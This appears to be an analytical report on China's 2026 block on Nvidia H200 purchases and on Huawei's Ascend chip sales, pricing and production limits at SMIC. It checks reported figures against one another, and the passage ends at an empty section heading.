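The summit produced no agreement on the H200. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that chip export controls were "not a major topic" and that the two sides had not discussed them at the bilateral meeting (Hunnicutt, 2026). He said in an interview that whether to buy the H200 would be "a sovereign decision for China" (ABS News Service, *China Holds Back Nvidia AI Chip Purchases Despite Trump-Xi Summit*, 2026).

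Trump was less consistent. He first said that the issue "didn't come up" and then that it "did come up", according to Fudan University's analysis *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). He said that China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to" and that it wanted to develop its own chips, but added that "something could happen on that".

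Greer's account and Trump's second version are compatible if the two presidents mentioned the H200 outside the formal talks, or if Greer meant only the export rules and not Chinese purchases. The two governments' summaries of the meeting don't settle the question, because neither explicitly mentioned technology competition, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

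A week after the summit, Nvidia said it was still unsure whether it could sell H200s in China (Caixin, *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China*, 2026). No breakthrough was reported in June. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that shipments had begun, but described the number as "very few" (The Standard, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). Any deliveries before the end of June must therefore have been tiny compared with the orders.

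### Why China kept the chips out

Chinese officials gave the companies no reasons in January, so their motives have to be inferred from later reporting, commentary in state media, and the officials' actions. Analysts have proposed three main motives: a desire to build a domestic chip industry, distrust of the security of American chips, and a desire for leverage over the United States.

Reuters reported in December that Chinese officials worried that access to advanced foreign chips would slow the development of domestic ones. Chinese chipmakers need customers to pay for development, find faults and write software. A large supply of H200s could take those customers away, especially for training, where Huawei's products are weakest.

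Wang and Delach found the same concern in Chinese state media. A *People's Daily* interview in July 2025 warned that Nvidia used CUDA to lock in customers and argued that China needed its own software tools. *Economic Daily* argued that even if the United States relaxed its restrictions, Chinese companies would still have to worry about the next interruption. The US reversals over the H20 were a recent example of this risk.

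Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) makes this distrust central to its explanation. The US think tank compares the H200 with Visa and Mastercard, which China kept out of its domestic payments market while its own network, UnionPay, improved. Merchants put up with worse service for years, and China gained a strong competitor. The parallel shows that Chinese officials have accepted harm to domestic businesses before. The harm may not be comparable, though, because a company with too few chips may fall behind in AI while it waits for domestic suppliers to improve.

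Brookings also argues that Chinese companies do not need American chips, citing DeepSeek's V4 model, which DeepSeek optimised to run on Huawei's chips. This is the weakest part of its case, because Brookings also says that Chinese AI companies would be delighted to have more American computing power, and those companies had tried to order enormous numbers of H200s.

Lutnick and Trump both said that China wanted to develop its own chips. Their statements are some evidence of this because they had access to the negotiations, but they also had an interest in blaming China for the failure of a policy they had defended. According to the Fudan analysis, American officials ignored the effect of their own licence conditions. That objection is fair for January and February, when the US terms were still delaying sales, but less convincing for May, when around ten Chinese companies had American permission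 to buy and, according to Reuters, had pulled back because of guidance from the Chinese government.

Chinese officials had security concerns about Nvidia's chips before the H200. The internet regulator had complained of alleged "backdoors" in the H20, and in August 2025 a *People's Daily* commentary asked how China could trust Nvidia without convincing proof that its chips were safe. Nvidia denied any wrongdoing. The H200 added to these concerns because the US terms require the chips to pass through the United States on their way to China. In May 2026, Reuters reported unease in Beijing that someone could tamper with them during that stop.

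A fourth source told Reuters that two recent supply-chain security regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet, had also increased scrutiny and set off a government-wide search for foreign dependencies in critical technology infrastructure. On this view, the possibility that the United States will cut off supply is a security risk, so security is difficult to separate from self-reliance.

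Fear of tampering alone does not explain how broad the block was. Officials could have dealt with much of that risk by keeping the H200 out of sensitive organisations, as in the plan Bloomberg reported on 8 January. Instead, less than a week later, they told commercial companies not to buy it unless necessary. The US transit route also does not easily explain the block on the RTX 5090D V2, since Nvidia had designed that card to comply with export controls without a special licence.

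In January, some analysts thought China was holding back purchases to gain leverage before Trump's visit to Beijing, then planned for April. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group said China was seeking bigger concessions on US technology controls. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said Chinese officials believed the United States was desperate to sell AI chips.

This strategy was reasonable given the history of the H20. Four months after China rejected that chip, Trump offered a much stronger one. The rejection may not have led to the better offer, but Chinese officials could have concluded that it did.

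The summit is evidence that bargaining was not China's main motive. If China was blocking purchases to win a concession on chips, the meeting was the obvious time to ask for one, yet Greer said that export controls did not come up. Chinese officials may have made their demands in private or decided to wait for a better offer. Waiting would be consistent with the Fudan analysis, which argued that China was unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. But no source has identified a concession that China asked for in return for buying H200s.

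The self-reliance explanation therefore fits the evidence best, provided that officials also worried about leaving China's AI companies short of computing power. The H200 is much stronger than the H20, and officials approved it on paper for the companies that needed it most but did not let it into the country. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that in July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers. Liu's *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount* linked the decision to a shortage of AI chips, not to any American concession.

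## Huawei's forecast of $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026

The Financial Times' *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China* reported on 1 May 2026 that Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips that year, up 60 percent from $7.5 billion in 2025. Huawei based the forecast on orders it had already received, most of them for the Ascend 950PR, which had entered mass production in March. It planned to launch an upgraded chip, the 950DT, in the fourth quarter. At the time of the report, Nvidia had not yet delivered an H200 to China.

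The newspaper attributed this to two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. Huawei did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Arámburo, who summarised the story for Reuters the same day, wrote that the agency could not immediately verify it. Other outlets, including The Deep Dive in *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue*, soon repeated the $12 billion figure without independently confirming it.

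### Orders, forecasts and revenue

An order is a customer's commitment to buy, but the supplier normally records revenue only when it delivers the goods, and the customer may cancel or postpone before then. A revenue forecast is the supplier's estimate of how much it will record in a given period. Huawei could therefore hold $20 billion in orders and forecast $12 billion in revenue for 2026 if it expected to deliver only $12 billion worth of chips that year.

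Huawei's forecast seems to depend on deliveries. The Financial Times' sources said it could rise if production grew faster than planned, which would be true only if Huawei had buyers for the extra chips or expected to find them. The $12 billion is therefore probably closer to an estimate of what Huawei could supply than of total customer demand.

It is unclear whether the $12 billion covers only chips or also the servers and networking equipment that Huawei sells with them. It equals roughly a tenth of Huawei's total revenue in 2025. It is more than half of the $21 billion in AI chips that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese suppliers to sell in 2026, but well below the $17.1 billion that Nvidia earned in China in its 2025 fiscal year, mostly from the H20.

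### The buyers

The Financial Times did not name Huawei's customers, but earlier reports had identified ByteDance as the largest. In December 2025 the technology news site TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet Icsmart, reported that ByteDance planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) on Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025. Its first order was worth tens of billions of yuan, and deliveries were due to begin soon. Those first chips were probably an older model, because Huawei did not send customers samples of the 950PR until January.

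ByteDance reportedly made the plan because it had been short of computing power since the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, and because use of its chatbot Doubao and its cloud business Volcano Engine was growing fast. The plan came before Chinese officials told companies in January not to buy H200s unless necessary.

If ByteDance carried out the plan in full, it would provide about 47 percent of Huawei's $12 billion. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow by $4.5 billion, less than ByteDance alone planned to spend, so its sales to all other customers would have to fall by about $1.1 billion. That is hard to reconcile with the orders Alibaba and Tencent were also placing. Huawei may have given ByteDance priority over existing customers, but it seems more likely that ByteDance would spend less than planned or receive some of its chips in 2027.

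Interest in the 950PR became public on 27 March in a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026). Two people said customer tests had gone well and that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to place orders. Huawei had previously struggled to sell large quantities of the Ascend 910C to private technology companies, despite a government campaign for domestic chips.

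Shortly before DeepSeek released its V4 model in late April, The Information reported in *DeepSeek's New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei* that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had placed bulk orders for hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips. It cited five people with direct knowledge of the purchases, who also said that the 950PR's price had risen 20 percent in the preceding weeks.

Demand surged again after the release. Reuters reported on 29 April, citing three people, that the same three companies were approaching Huawei about new orders. Two of the people said cloud companies and businesses that rent out AI chips were also scrambling to order. These were partly enquiries, and Huawei may not have counted them in the forecast that the Financial Times reported two days later.

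No report gives the number of chips each company ordered, and ByteDance is the only one of the three with a reported budget. Any cancellation fees are also unknown. The evidence that all three were buying is fairly good, since several news organisations reported it from their own sources, but a precise division of the $12 billion among them would be guesswork.

The Financial Times story also gives a reason these companies could not use H200s instead. One source said China had told technology companies to support domestic producers and use Nvidia chips only in other countries. The United States required that Nvidia chips ordered by Chinese customers be used only in China, so a company that obeyed both governments could not use H200s anywhere.

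DeepSeek was later added to the list of large customers. In September, TechNode (2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that the company planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre it was building in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek had not confirmed the plan. The research group Epoch AI lacks a reliable price for the chip and assumes $20,000, at which 160,000 would cost $3.2 billion. But the site might not begin partial operations until late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, so the plan may add little to Huawei's revenue in 2026.

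### The Ascend 950PR

Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for inference, particularly prefill, the step in which the chip processes the user's query. It is less suited to decode, the step that generates the answer, because decode depends more on memory bandwidth.

The table compares the 950PR with its planned successor and two Nvidia chips. The figures for Huawei's chips come from Epoch AI, except the 950PR's price, which Reuters reported in March. The Nvidia speeds are double the chips' 16-bit speeds, and the Nvidia prices are an eighth of the reported price of an eight-chip module.

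| Chip | Computing power (trillion 8-bit operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Price per chip in China (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 | 50,000–70,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 144 | 4.0 | No reliable figure |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | About 150,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,978 | 141 | 4.8 | About 187,500 |

The 950PR has about half the H200's computing power and almost as much memory, but only a third of its memory bandwidth. If a model has to read 40 GB of weights to generate each token, an H200 could read them in about 8 milliseconds, while a 950PR would need 25. The gap would be smaller during prefill, when the model processes the prompt, because prefill depends mostly on computing power.

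Reuters reported that the 950PR "significantly outperforms" the H20. The 950PR has more than three times the H20's computing power, but the H20 could still be better for decode because it has two and a half times the memory bandwidth.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* places the 950PR's performance between Nvidia's H100 and H200. Those two chips have the same raw computing power, so the 950PR can't fall between them on that measure. Epoch AI's estimate of about half an H100 fits the specifications better. Tom's Hardware also gives an estimate that the 950PR is 2.8 times as fast as the H20, but warns that nobody can verify it because Nvidia's Hopper chips don't natively support the 4-bit number format.

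A chip can process more numbers per second if each one takes up fewer bits. The 950PR can perform 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. Numbers with fewer bits also take less time to fetch from memory. They are less precise, but this often harms inference less than training.

According to Tom's Hardware, the 950PR was the only Chinese AI chip that supported FP8, an 8-bit format. Without FP8, the 910C would have to do the same work with 16-bit numbers, at 780 trillion operations per second, which would make the 950PR 28 percent faster. This may explain why Reuters' sources described the 950PR's computing power as only a small improvement on the 910C's. The 950PR has half the 910C's bandwidth.

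Accounts of the 950PR's memory differ. Reuters described a standard version with DDR, the ordinary kind of computer memory, for about 50,000 yuan, and a premium version with HBM for about 70,000. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, consists of stacked memory chips placed right next to the processor. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably does not use HBM, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM. Huawei had little access to HBM, and Epoch AI suggests that Huawei was saving its supply for the 950DT. If there are two versions, the bandwidth in the table may describe only one.

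The 950PR's low price partly makes up for its weaknesses. For the price of four H200s, a customer could buy fifteen 950PRs at 50,000 yuan each. Together, they would have nearly twice the computing power and 25 percent more bandwidth. But they would need more servers and connections between chips, and Huawei's software would probably waste more of their capacity. The 20 percent price rise in the spring would make the comparison less favourable, as would choosing the premium version.

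These prices also allow a rough check of the $12 billion forecast. Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 950PRs in 2026, according to two of Reuters' sources. At 50,000 to 70,000 yuan each, they would bring in $5.2 billion to $7.2 billion. A 20 percent price increase on every chip would raise the range to $6.2 billion to $8.7 billion. That fits the report that the 950PR accounted for most of the orders. Huawei would have to earn the other $3.3 billion to $6.8 billion from older chips, the 950DT and perhaps the equipment around them.

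At 50,000 yuan per chip, the 40 billion yuan ByteDance planned to spend would buy 800,000 950PRs, more than Huawei planned to ship to all its customers.

### How close the 950PR is to CUDA

BNN Bloomberg reported that customers were much happier with the 950PR than with its predecessor because it was more compatible with CUDA and responded faster. Developers could more easily move models written for Nvidia's chips to the 950PR, though BNN Bloomberg did not suggest that CUDA programs would run on it unchanged.

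Moving a model still took considerable work. Developers told the Financial Times that CANN had improved but was still significantly behind CUDA. Users had complained that it was hard to use, which greatly increased their operating costs.

Estimates of how many developers use Huawei's software vary enormously. Tom's Hardware puts the number for CANN at more than four million. In September, Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, said that its AI chip ecosystem had 5,270 monthly active developers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The larger number may include everyone who has ever registered. The smaller one is probably a better guide to how many people can fix a problem with an Ascend chip, though Huawei's definition of "active" is unclear.

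### Running DeepSeek V4 on Ascend

DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters (weights) and V4-Flash with 284 billion. At 8 bits per weight, V4-Pro would need 1,600 GB of memory for its weights alone, so a single copy would require at least thirteen 950PRs. The chips would have to exchange intermediate results constantly while answering a query. Huawei therefore sells "supernodes", systems that link many Ascend chips closely enough to work on the same task.

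Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's engineers worked directly with DeepSeek before the release of its V4 model, and that DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to optimise V4 but did not offer the same to Nvidia or AMD. Huawei adapted its whole line of supernodes so that customers could run V4 on them from the day it was released.

The Deep Dive reports that DeepSeek delayed V4 for months while it rewrote the model's architecture for Huawei and Cambricon chips, but does not give its source. A long delay would be plausible because moving code from CUDA to CANN takes a lot of work.

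The achievement was mostly limited to inference. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that DeepSeek did most of V4's training on Nvidia chips. In September, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that leading Chinese laboratories still relied largely on Nvidia to train their models but used more domestic chips to run them. DeepSeek also does not plan to use the 950DTs in its Inner Mongolia data centre for training, although Tom's Hardware describes the 950DT as a training chip.

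It is also doubtful that DeepSeek was already serving most V4 users from the new chips in April. Tom's Hardware says DeepSeek's own infrastructure runs on Ascend. But Reuters reported that DeepSeek said at the time that V4-Pro's price could fall significantly in the second half of the year, once Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes "ship at scale". DeepSeek expected its computing power to remain constrained until then.

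V4 mattered to other buyers because they could sell it too. DeepSeek published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and commercialise the model. Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud businesses offered it the day it came out, and Alibaba matched DeepSeek's prices. If Ascend chips made inference cheaper and DeepSeek later cut its prices as a result, cloud companies would need cheap computing power of their own to match them.

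DeepSeek's work also reduced the risk of buying from Huawei. A cloud company considering the 950PR would normally have to pay its engineers to adapt a large model to the chip before it knew how well the model would run. With V4, DeepSeek and Huawei had already done much of that work. The benefit was smaller for a company that mainly wanted to run its own models, as ByteDance does with Doubao, because those would still need adapting.

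DeepSeek later released software tools to help other developers use Ascend chips, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian summary of a report by The Register. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, said that leading AI laboratories considered CUDA less important than they had two years earlier. HiSilicon has an interest in saying so, and the complaints about CANN suggest that many developers still disagreed in the spring.

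V4 also runs on Nvidia chips, since DeepSeek published its weights in standard formats. The model therefore increased demand for AI chips in general. Huawei benefited especially because its chips were ready for V4 while the H200 was still unavailable in China.

### Evidence since May

Huawei has neither confirmed nor withdrawn the $12 billion forecast, and no newer figure for its 2026 AI chip revenue has appeared. Its first-half results, published on 31 August, showed total revenue of 467.8 billion yuan, up 9.6 percent. The filing did not break down revenue or profit by business segment (Caixin Global, 2026), so it does not show how much came from AI chips.

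Huawei said that revenue had grown in all its businesses, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36 per cent on rising costs* (2026). It also said it was reviewing its full-year outlook because of external uncertainty and higher costs. That outlook covered the whole company, so the review is weak evidence that the AI chip business was behind schedule. Inventories had grown 42 percent since the end of 2025. Some of the increase could have been chips or components for deliveries later in the year, but Huawei did not say.

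A half-year figure for AI chips, which Huawei did not publish, would have been a poor guide to full-year revenue. Huawei planned to begin full-scale shipments of the 950PR in the second half, and the 950DT was not due until the fourth quarter. Several months of strong orders could therefore have produced little revenue by June.

In September, Wang said Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to more than 370 customers. This is the best public evidence that the company was delivering systems in quantity and had customers well beyond the internet giants. Revenue can't be calculated from these figures, though, because Wang did not name the customers, break down the shipments or say how many chips a supernode contains.

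By mid-September Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, The Straits Times reported, and told customers that components were in short supply. Higher prices would increase revenue from the same number of chips, unless customers had already agreed a lower price. Eric Xu, another senior Huawei executive, said around the end of September that the company could not make enough chips to meet demand even in China, according to ServerNews. Xu also said that Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's there, though Nvidia had shipped few there that year.

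Outside estimates are consistent with rapid growth, but none is a real test of the forecast. In June, the research firm TrendForce expected suppliers led by Huawei and Cambricon to take 56 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, up from 46 percent, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). The larger share would raise their sales by about 22 percent if the market stayed the same size, so to meet the forecast Huawei would also need a larger market or gains against its Chinese rivals. The investment research firm Bernstein also put Huawei's 2026 AI chip revenue at roughly $12 billion, according to a summary by Aigazine, but the summary does not explain how Bernstein reached it.

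The forecast therefore still looks plausible, and rising prices could push revenue above it. The main risk is late delivery rather than weak demand. Huawei has to manufacture and deliver most of the 950PRs in the second half of the year, and any that reach customers after December will not count towards 2026 revenue.

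## How many chips Huawei could make in 2026

Huawei's production capacity limited how quickly it could turn orders into revenue. It planned to ship about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026. That plan depended on SMIC, which has to make processors without the most advanced equipment. Huawei's more powerful chips also needed a type of memory that China had barely begun to produce.

### From wafer to accelerator

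Chipmakers build processors on silicon wafers, usually 300 millimetres across. Lithography machines project circuit patterns onto the wafer, layer by layer. The most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength lets them print very fine lines in a single exposure. SMIC cannot buy these machines because of export controls, and China is still developing its own, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). SMIC instead uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and splits each fine pattern across several exposures. This method, called multipatterning, is slower and more expensive, and each extra exposure can introduce defects.

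SMIC makes the 950PR on a process called N+3. Tom's Hardware puts N+3 in the 7-nanometre class, while TechInsights' *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C* compares it with the industry's 5-nanometre processes. Nanometre labels no longer correspond to a physical measurement, so transistor density is a better guide. Epoch AI gives N+3 a density of 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half that of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

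After the last layer, the manufacturer tests the wafer and cuts it into pieces called dies. A packaging company then joins the good dies to memory and other components. The 950PR has two compute dies. In a chip with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the dies and memory usually sit side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon with thousands of fine wires. A fault at this stage can waste parts that already passed testing. For the older 910C, Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of packages work. Huawei has not published this percentage for any Ascend chip.

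### How much yield matters

Yield is the share of dies that work. If defects are equally common everywhere on a wafer, yield falls exponentially as dies get larger. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip. If 70 percent of those dies worked, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density.

Huawei made the 950's dies smaller than the 910C's, at about 400 square millimetres instead of 665. In the same illustration, the yield would be about 35 percent for the smaller die and 18 percent for the larger one. A wafer has room for roughly 140 of the smaller dies or 80 of the larger ones, so it would provide enough good dies for about 25 of the new chips, compared with seven 910Cs.

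At that rate, 750,000 950PRs would require about 30,000 wafers, or 37,000 if a fifth of the packages failed. This is a rough estimate of how much of SMIC's capacity Huawei would need. The true number could be quite different, because SMIC's yield is unknown and chip designers can often sell a die with a few faulty sections switched off.

Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, and expected it to stop being the bottleneck for Ascend chips. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of 20,000. Even at 20,000 a month, 37,000 wafers would take up less than two months of production.

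But Huawei also needs SMIC to make its phone chips. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, said China's advanced chip capacity could not satisfy demand for both phone and AI chips, 虎嗅网 reports. On the same yield assumptions, 30 million phone chips would take more than 90,000 wafers, about two and a half times as many as the 950PRs would. Huawei could make more AI chips by making fewer phones, so the limit on processors is partly a commercial choice.

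### The shortage of memory

Huawei has fewer ways around the shortage of HBM, which Epoch AI considers the main limit on its production. US export controls have cut Huawei off from the latest HBM made by the leading suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

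Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production by working out how many chips each source of memory could support. The table gives its median estimates. The last column converts them into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated processing power.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably ordinary memory from Chinese suppliers | 379,000 |
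| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese HBM for 240,000 chips, smuggled HBM for 80,000 | 162,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

The total would be nearly double the 800,000 Ascend chips that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in 2025. It matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. Together, the chips would have less than 4 percent of the computing power of those Nvidia produces in 2026, or 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

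The figures for smuggled memory are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI infers them from unusual increases in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and describes the result as highly speculative. The 950DT estimate also depends on CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer. Epoch AI models CXMT's HBM wafer starts as rising from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. It allows five months between starting an HBM wafer and finishing the AI chip, so most of that increase would come too late to raise 2026 chip production.

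Epoch AI believes the 950PR does not use HBM. If so, the chip avoids this problem, and 750,000 is more believable than it would be for a chip with faster memory.

### Testing the figure of 750,000

The 750,000 figure comes from two unnamed people cited in a March Reuters story, *Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders*. RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, repeated it the same day. Tom's Hardware later gave the same number, and Epoch AI took it from Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's estimate therefore doesn't independently confirm the figure, although its analysis suggests that Huawei could find enough memory.

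Huawei's earlier plan for 2026 was smaller. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei aimed to make 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend range, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. With two compute dies in each chip, 750,000 950PRs alone would use 1.5 million dies, and Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million chips would use 3 million. Huawei may have raised its target during the winter, and the smaller die would have helped because each wafer produces many more of them.

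If 750,000 950PRs brought in all of the $12 billion that Huawei reportedly expected from AI chips, each would have to sell for an average of $16,000. The prices reported in March were 50,000 to 70,000 yuan, or roughly $7,000 to $10,000. 虎嗅网 reports that the price rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000 by October. Selling 750,000 chips at 80,000 yuan (about $12,000) each would bring in $8.9 billion. Even at the higher price, Huawei would therefore need substantial revenue from other products to reach $12 billion.

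In September, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for an accelerator card with its 950DT chip, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The price had risen by 20 to 50 percent in two months, depending on the contract, because high-bandwidth memory had become more expensive. The Straits Times put the increase at 60 percent. The card costs far more than the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips would cost about $6 billion at the September price and use up half of the 950DT production that Epoch AI estimated for 2026.

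If Huawei sold all 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate at $37,255 each, it would earn nearly $12 billion from them. Even at $20,000 each, they would bring in $6.4 billion, and adding the 950PRs at their March prices would raise the total to between $11.6 billion and $13.6 billion, before any 910C sales. Huawei's forecast therefore suggests that it expects to deliver fewer chips to customers in 2026 than Epoch AI expects it to make. That would be reasonable for the 950DT, which is due so late in the year. Huawei also keeps some Ascend chips for its own data centres, and these may not count as chip sales.

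### What an eight-month production cycle implies

JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a new wafer into a finished, packaged Ascend processor, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC takes about three months on similar processes. Multipatterning probably explains part of the difference, because it requires each wafer to go through the lithography machines more times.

If a chip takes eight months to make, the chips Huawei finished in 2026 came from wafers that SMIC started between May 2025 and April 2026. The table applies the same delay to the year's main events.

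| Event | Date | Earliest finished chip from a wafer started in response |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese officials tell companies not to buy H200s unless necessary | 13 January | Mid-September 2026 |
| Reuters reports that ByteDance and Alibaba plan to order the 950PR | 27 March | Late November 2026 |
| DeepSeek releases V4 | Late April | Late December 2026 |
| The Financial Times reports Huawei's revenue forecast | 1 May | January 2027 |

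If SMIC had started the same number of wafers every month, only about 30 percent of Huawei's 2026 chips would have come from wafers started after the January instruction. The share would be larger if production were growing. Chinese policy could also have had an earlier influence if Huawei ordered extra wafers in 2025 because it expected strong demand. But the orders that followed V4 would have had very little time to increase the number of chips made in 2026.

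Those orders could more easily change who received the chips. Huawei could give a new customer priority, ask an existing one to wait, or charge more. It could also change its mix of products fairly late, because the 950PR and 950DT use the same compute die. If HBM arrived sooner than expected, Huawei could package more of its dies as 950DTs and fewer as 950PRs.

The 2026 total could still change somewhat after April. Better yields would produce more good dies from wafers already in the factory, and SMIC could move urgent wafers ahead of others. The 950PR may also take less than the estimated eight months to make. If it took six, wafers started as late as the end of June could still be finished in 2026.

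Huawei's timetable raises some doubt about the estimate. In March, Reuters reported that mass production of the 950PR would begin in April, while the Financial Times later dated it to March. If SMIC started the first large batches of wafers in March and production took eight months, the first chips would not be ready until November, leaving Huawei two months to receive all 750,000. More likely, SMIC had started many of the wafers by late 2025 and "mass production" referred to a later stage, or the cycle was shorter than eight months.

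### What Huawei announced in September

Huawei acknowledged the shortage at its annual conference in Shanghai in September. Jon Peddie, a graphics industry analyst, called this "a candid admission that supply cannot keep up" in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). Eric Xu said that Huawei could not meet demand even in China and urged its suppliers to work faster and make more, according to 虎嗅网. The 910C had already sold out in China by late August, Liang reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026).

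The shortage also affected Huawei's plans abroad. Xu said the company had no plans for a full overseas expansion of Ascend, which Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, treated as a suspension of the global launch. Huawei still planned to rent clusters of Ascend 950s to foreign customers through its cloud service from 30 November, after starting in China on 30 September, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

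The 950DT was still due in the fourth quarter, as Huawei announced in 2025. TechNode reported that DeepSeek's timetable for installing the chip depended on how many Huawei could make. Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg, also said component shortages were limiting Huawei's output.

Huawei did bring forward the next generation. Fortune (2025) had reported a launch date of the fourth quarter of 2027 for the Ascend 960. Huawei has now split it into two chips:

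- **Ascend 960DT.** Huawei moved this chip to the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, as dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026) also reports.
- **Ascend 960PR.** This chip is due in the third quarter of 2027, one quarter early, according to 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*.

Launching the 960 earlier would not necessarily give Huawei more chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same N+3 process as the 950, so the two generations would compete for the same production lines. With an eight-month production cycle, SMIC would have to start the first 960DT wafers by the end of July 2026 to finish them by the end of March 2027, so those wafers would not add to Huawei's 2026 output.

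It is also unclear how many 960s Huawei will connect in one system. *中國輝達？* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網, reports that the new 960 supernode links 4,096 chips, down from the planned 15,488, and cites experts who blame limited production capacity and HBM. Shilov's headline refers to clusters of 15,488, however, so the smaller number may describe only one version.

Reports also disagree about which chips were in the more than 1,000 supernodes that Huawei said it had deployed. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) says they contained the older 910C, while 董 says they were 950 systems. TechNode's version fits production more easily. A thousand 910C systems, at 384 chips each, would contain 384,000 chips. A thousand of the 1,024-chip 950 supernodes that Huawei showed in July would need more than a million chips, but it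 planned to ship only 750,000 950PRs in the whole year.

### The Horinger data centre

In November, Cottier and Bye (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026) used satellite images to count and measure the cooling equipment on the buildings of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. From this they estimated how much electricity the computers inside could use, and then how many chips that electricity could support.

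They concluded that Horinger was running about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together, these chips have as much processing power as 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Huawei's total estimated production for 2026 is 880,000 H100 equivalents. This would fill about eleven data centres like Horinger, but it is roughly three-quarters of what Colossus 2 alone contains. The 750,000 950PRs would provide about a third of Colossus 2's processing power.

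The number of 950PRs Huawei made cannot be confirmed from Horinger. Cottier and Bye based the mix of chips partly on Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's sales, and they assume that chips go into use four months after they are sold. Most 950PRs from the second half of 2026 would therefore not be running until late that year or 2027. A later building at Horinger is meant to hold up to 100,000 Ascend 950s, but Epoch AI does not expect it to open until early 2028 (*Huawei Horinger*, 2026).

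## The limited approvals from July and the stockpile in Hong Kong

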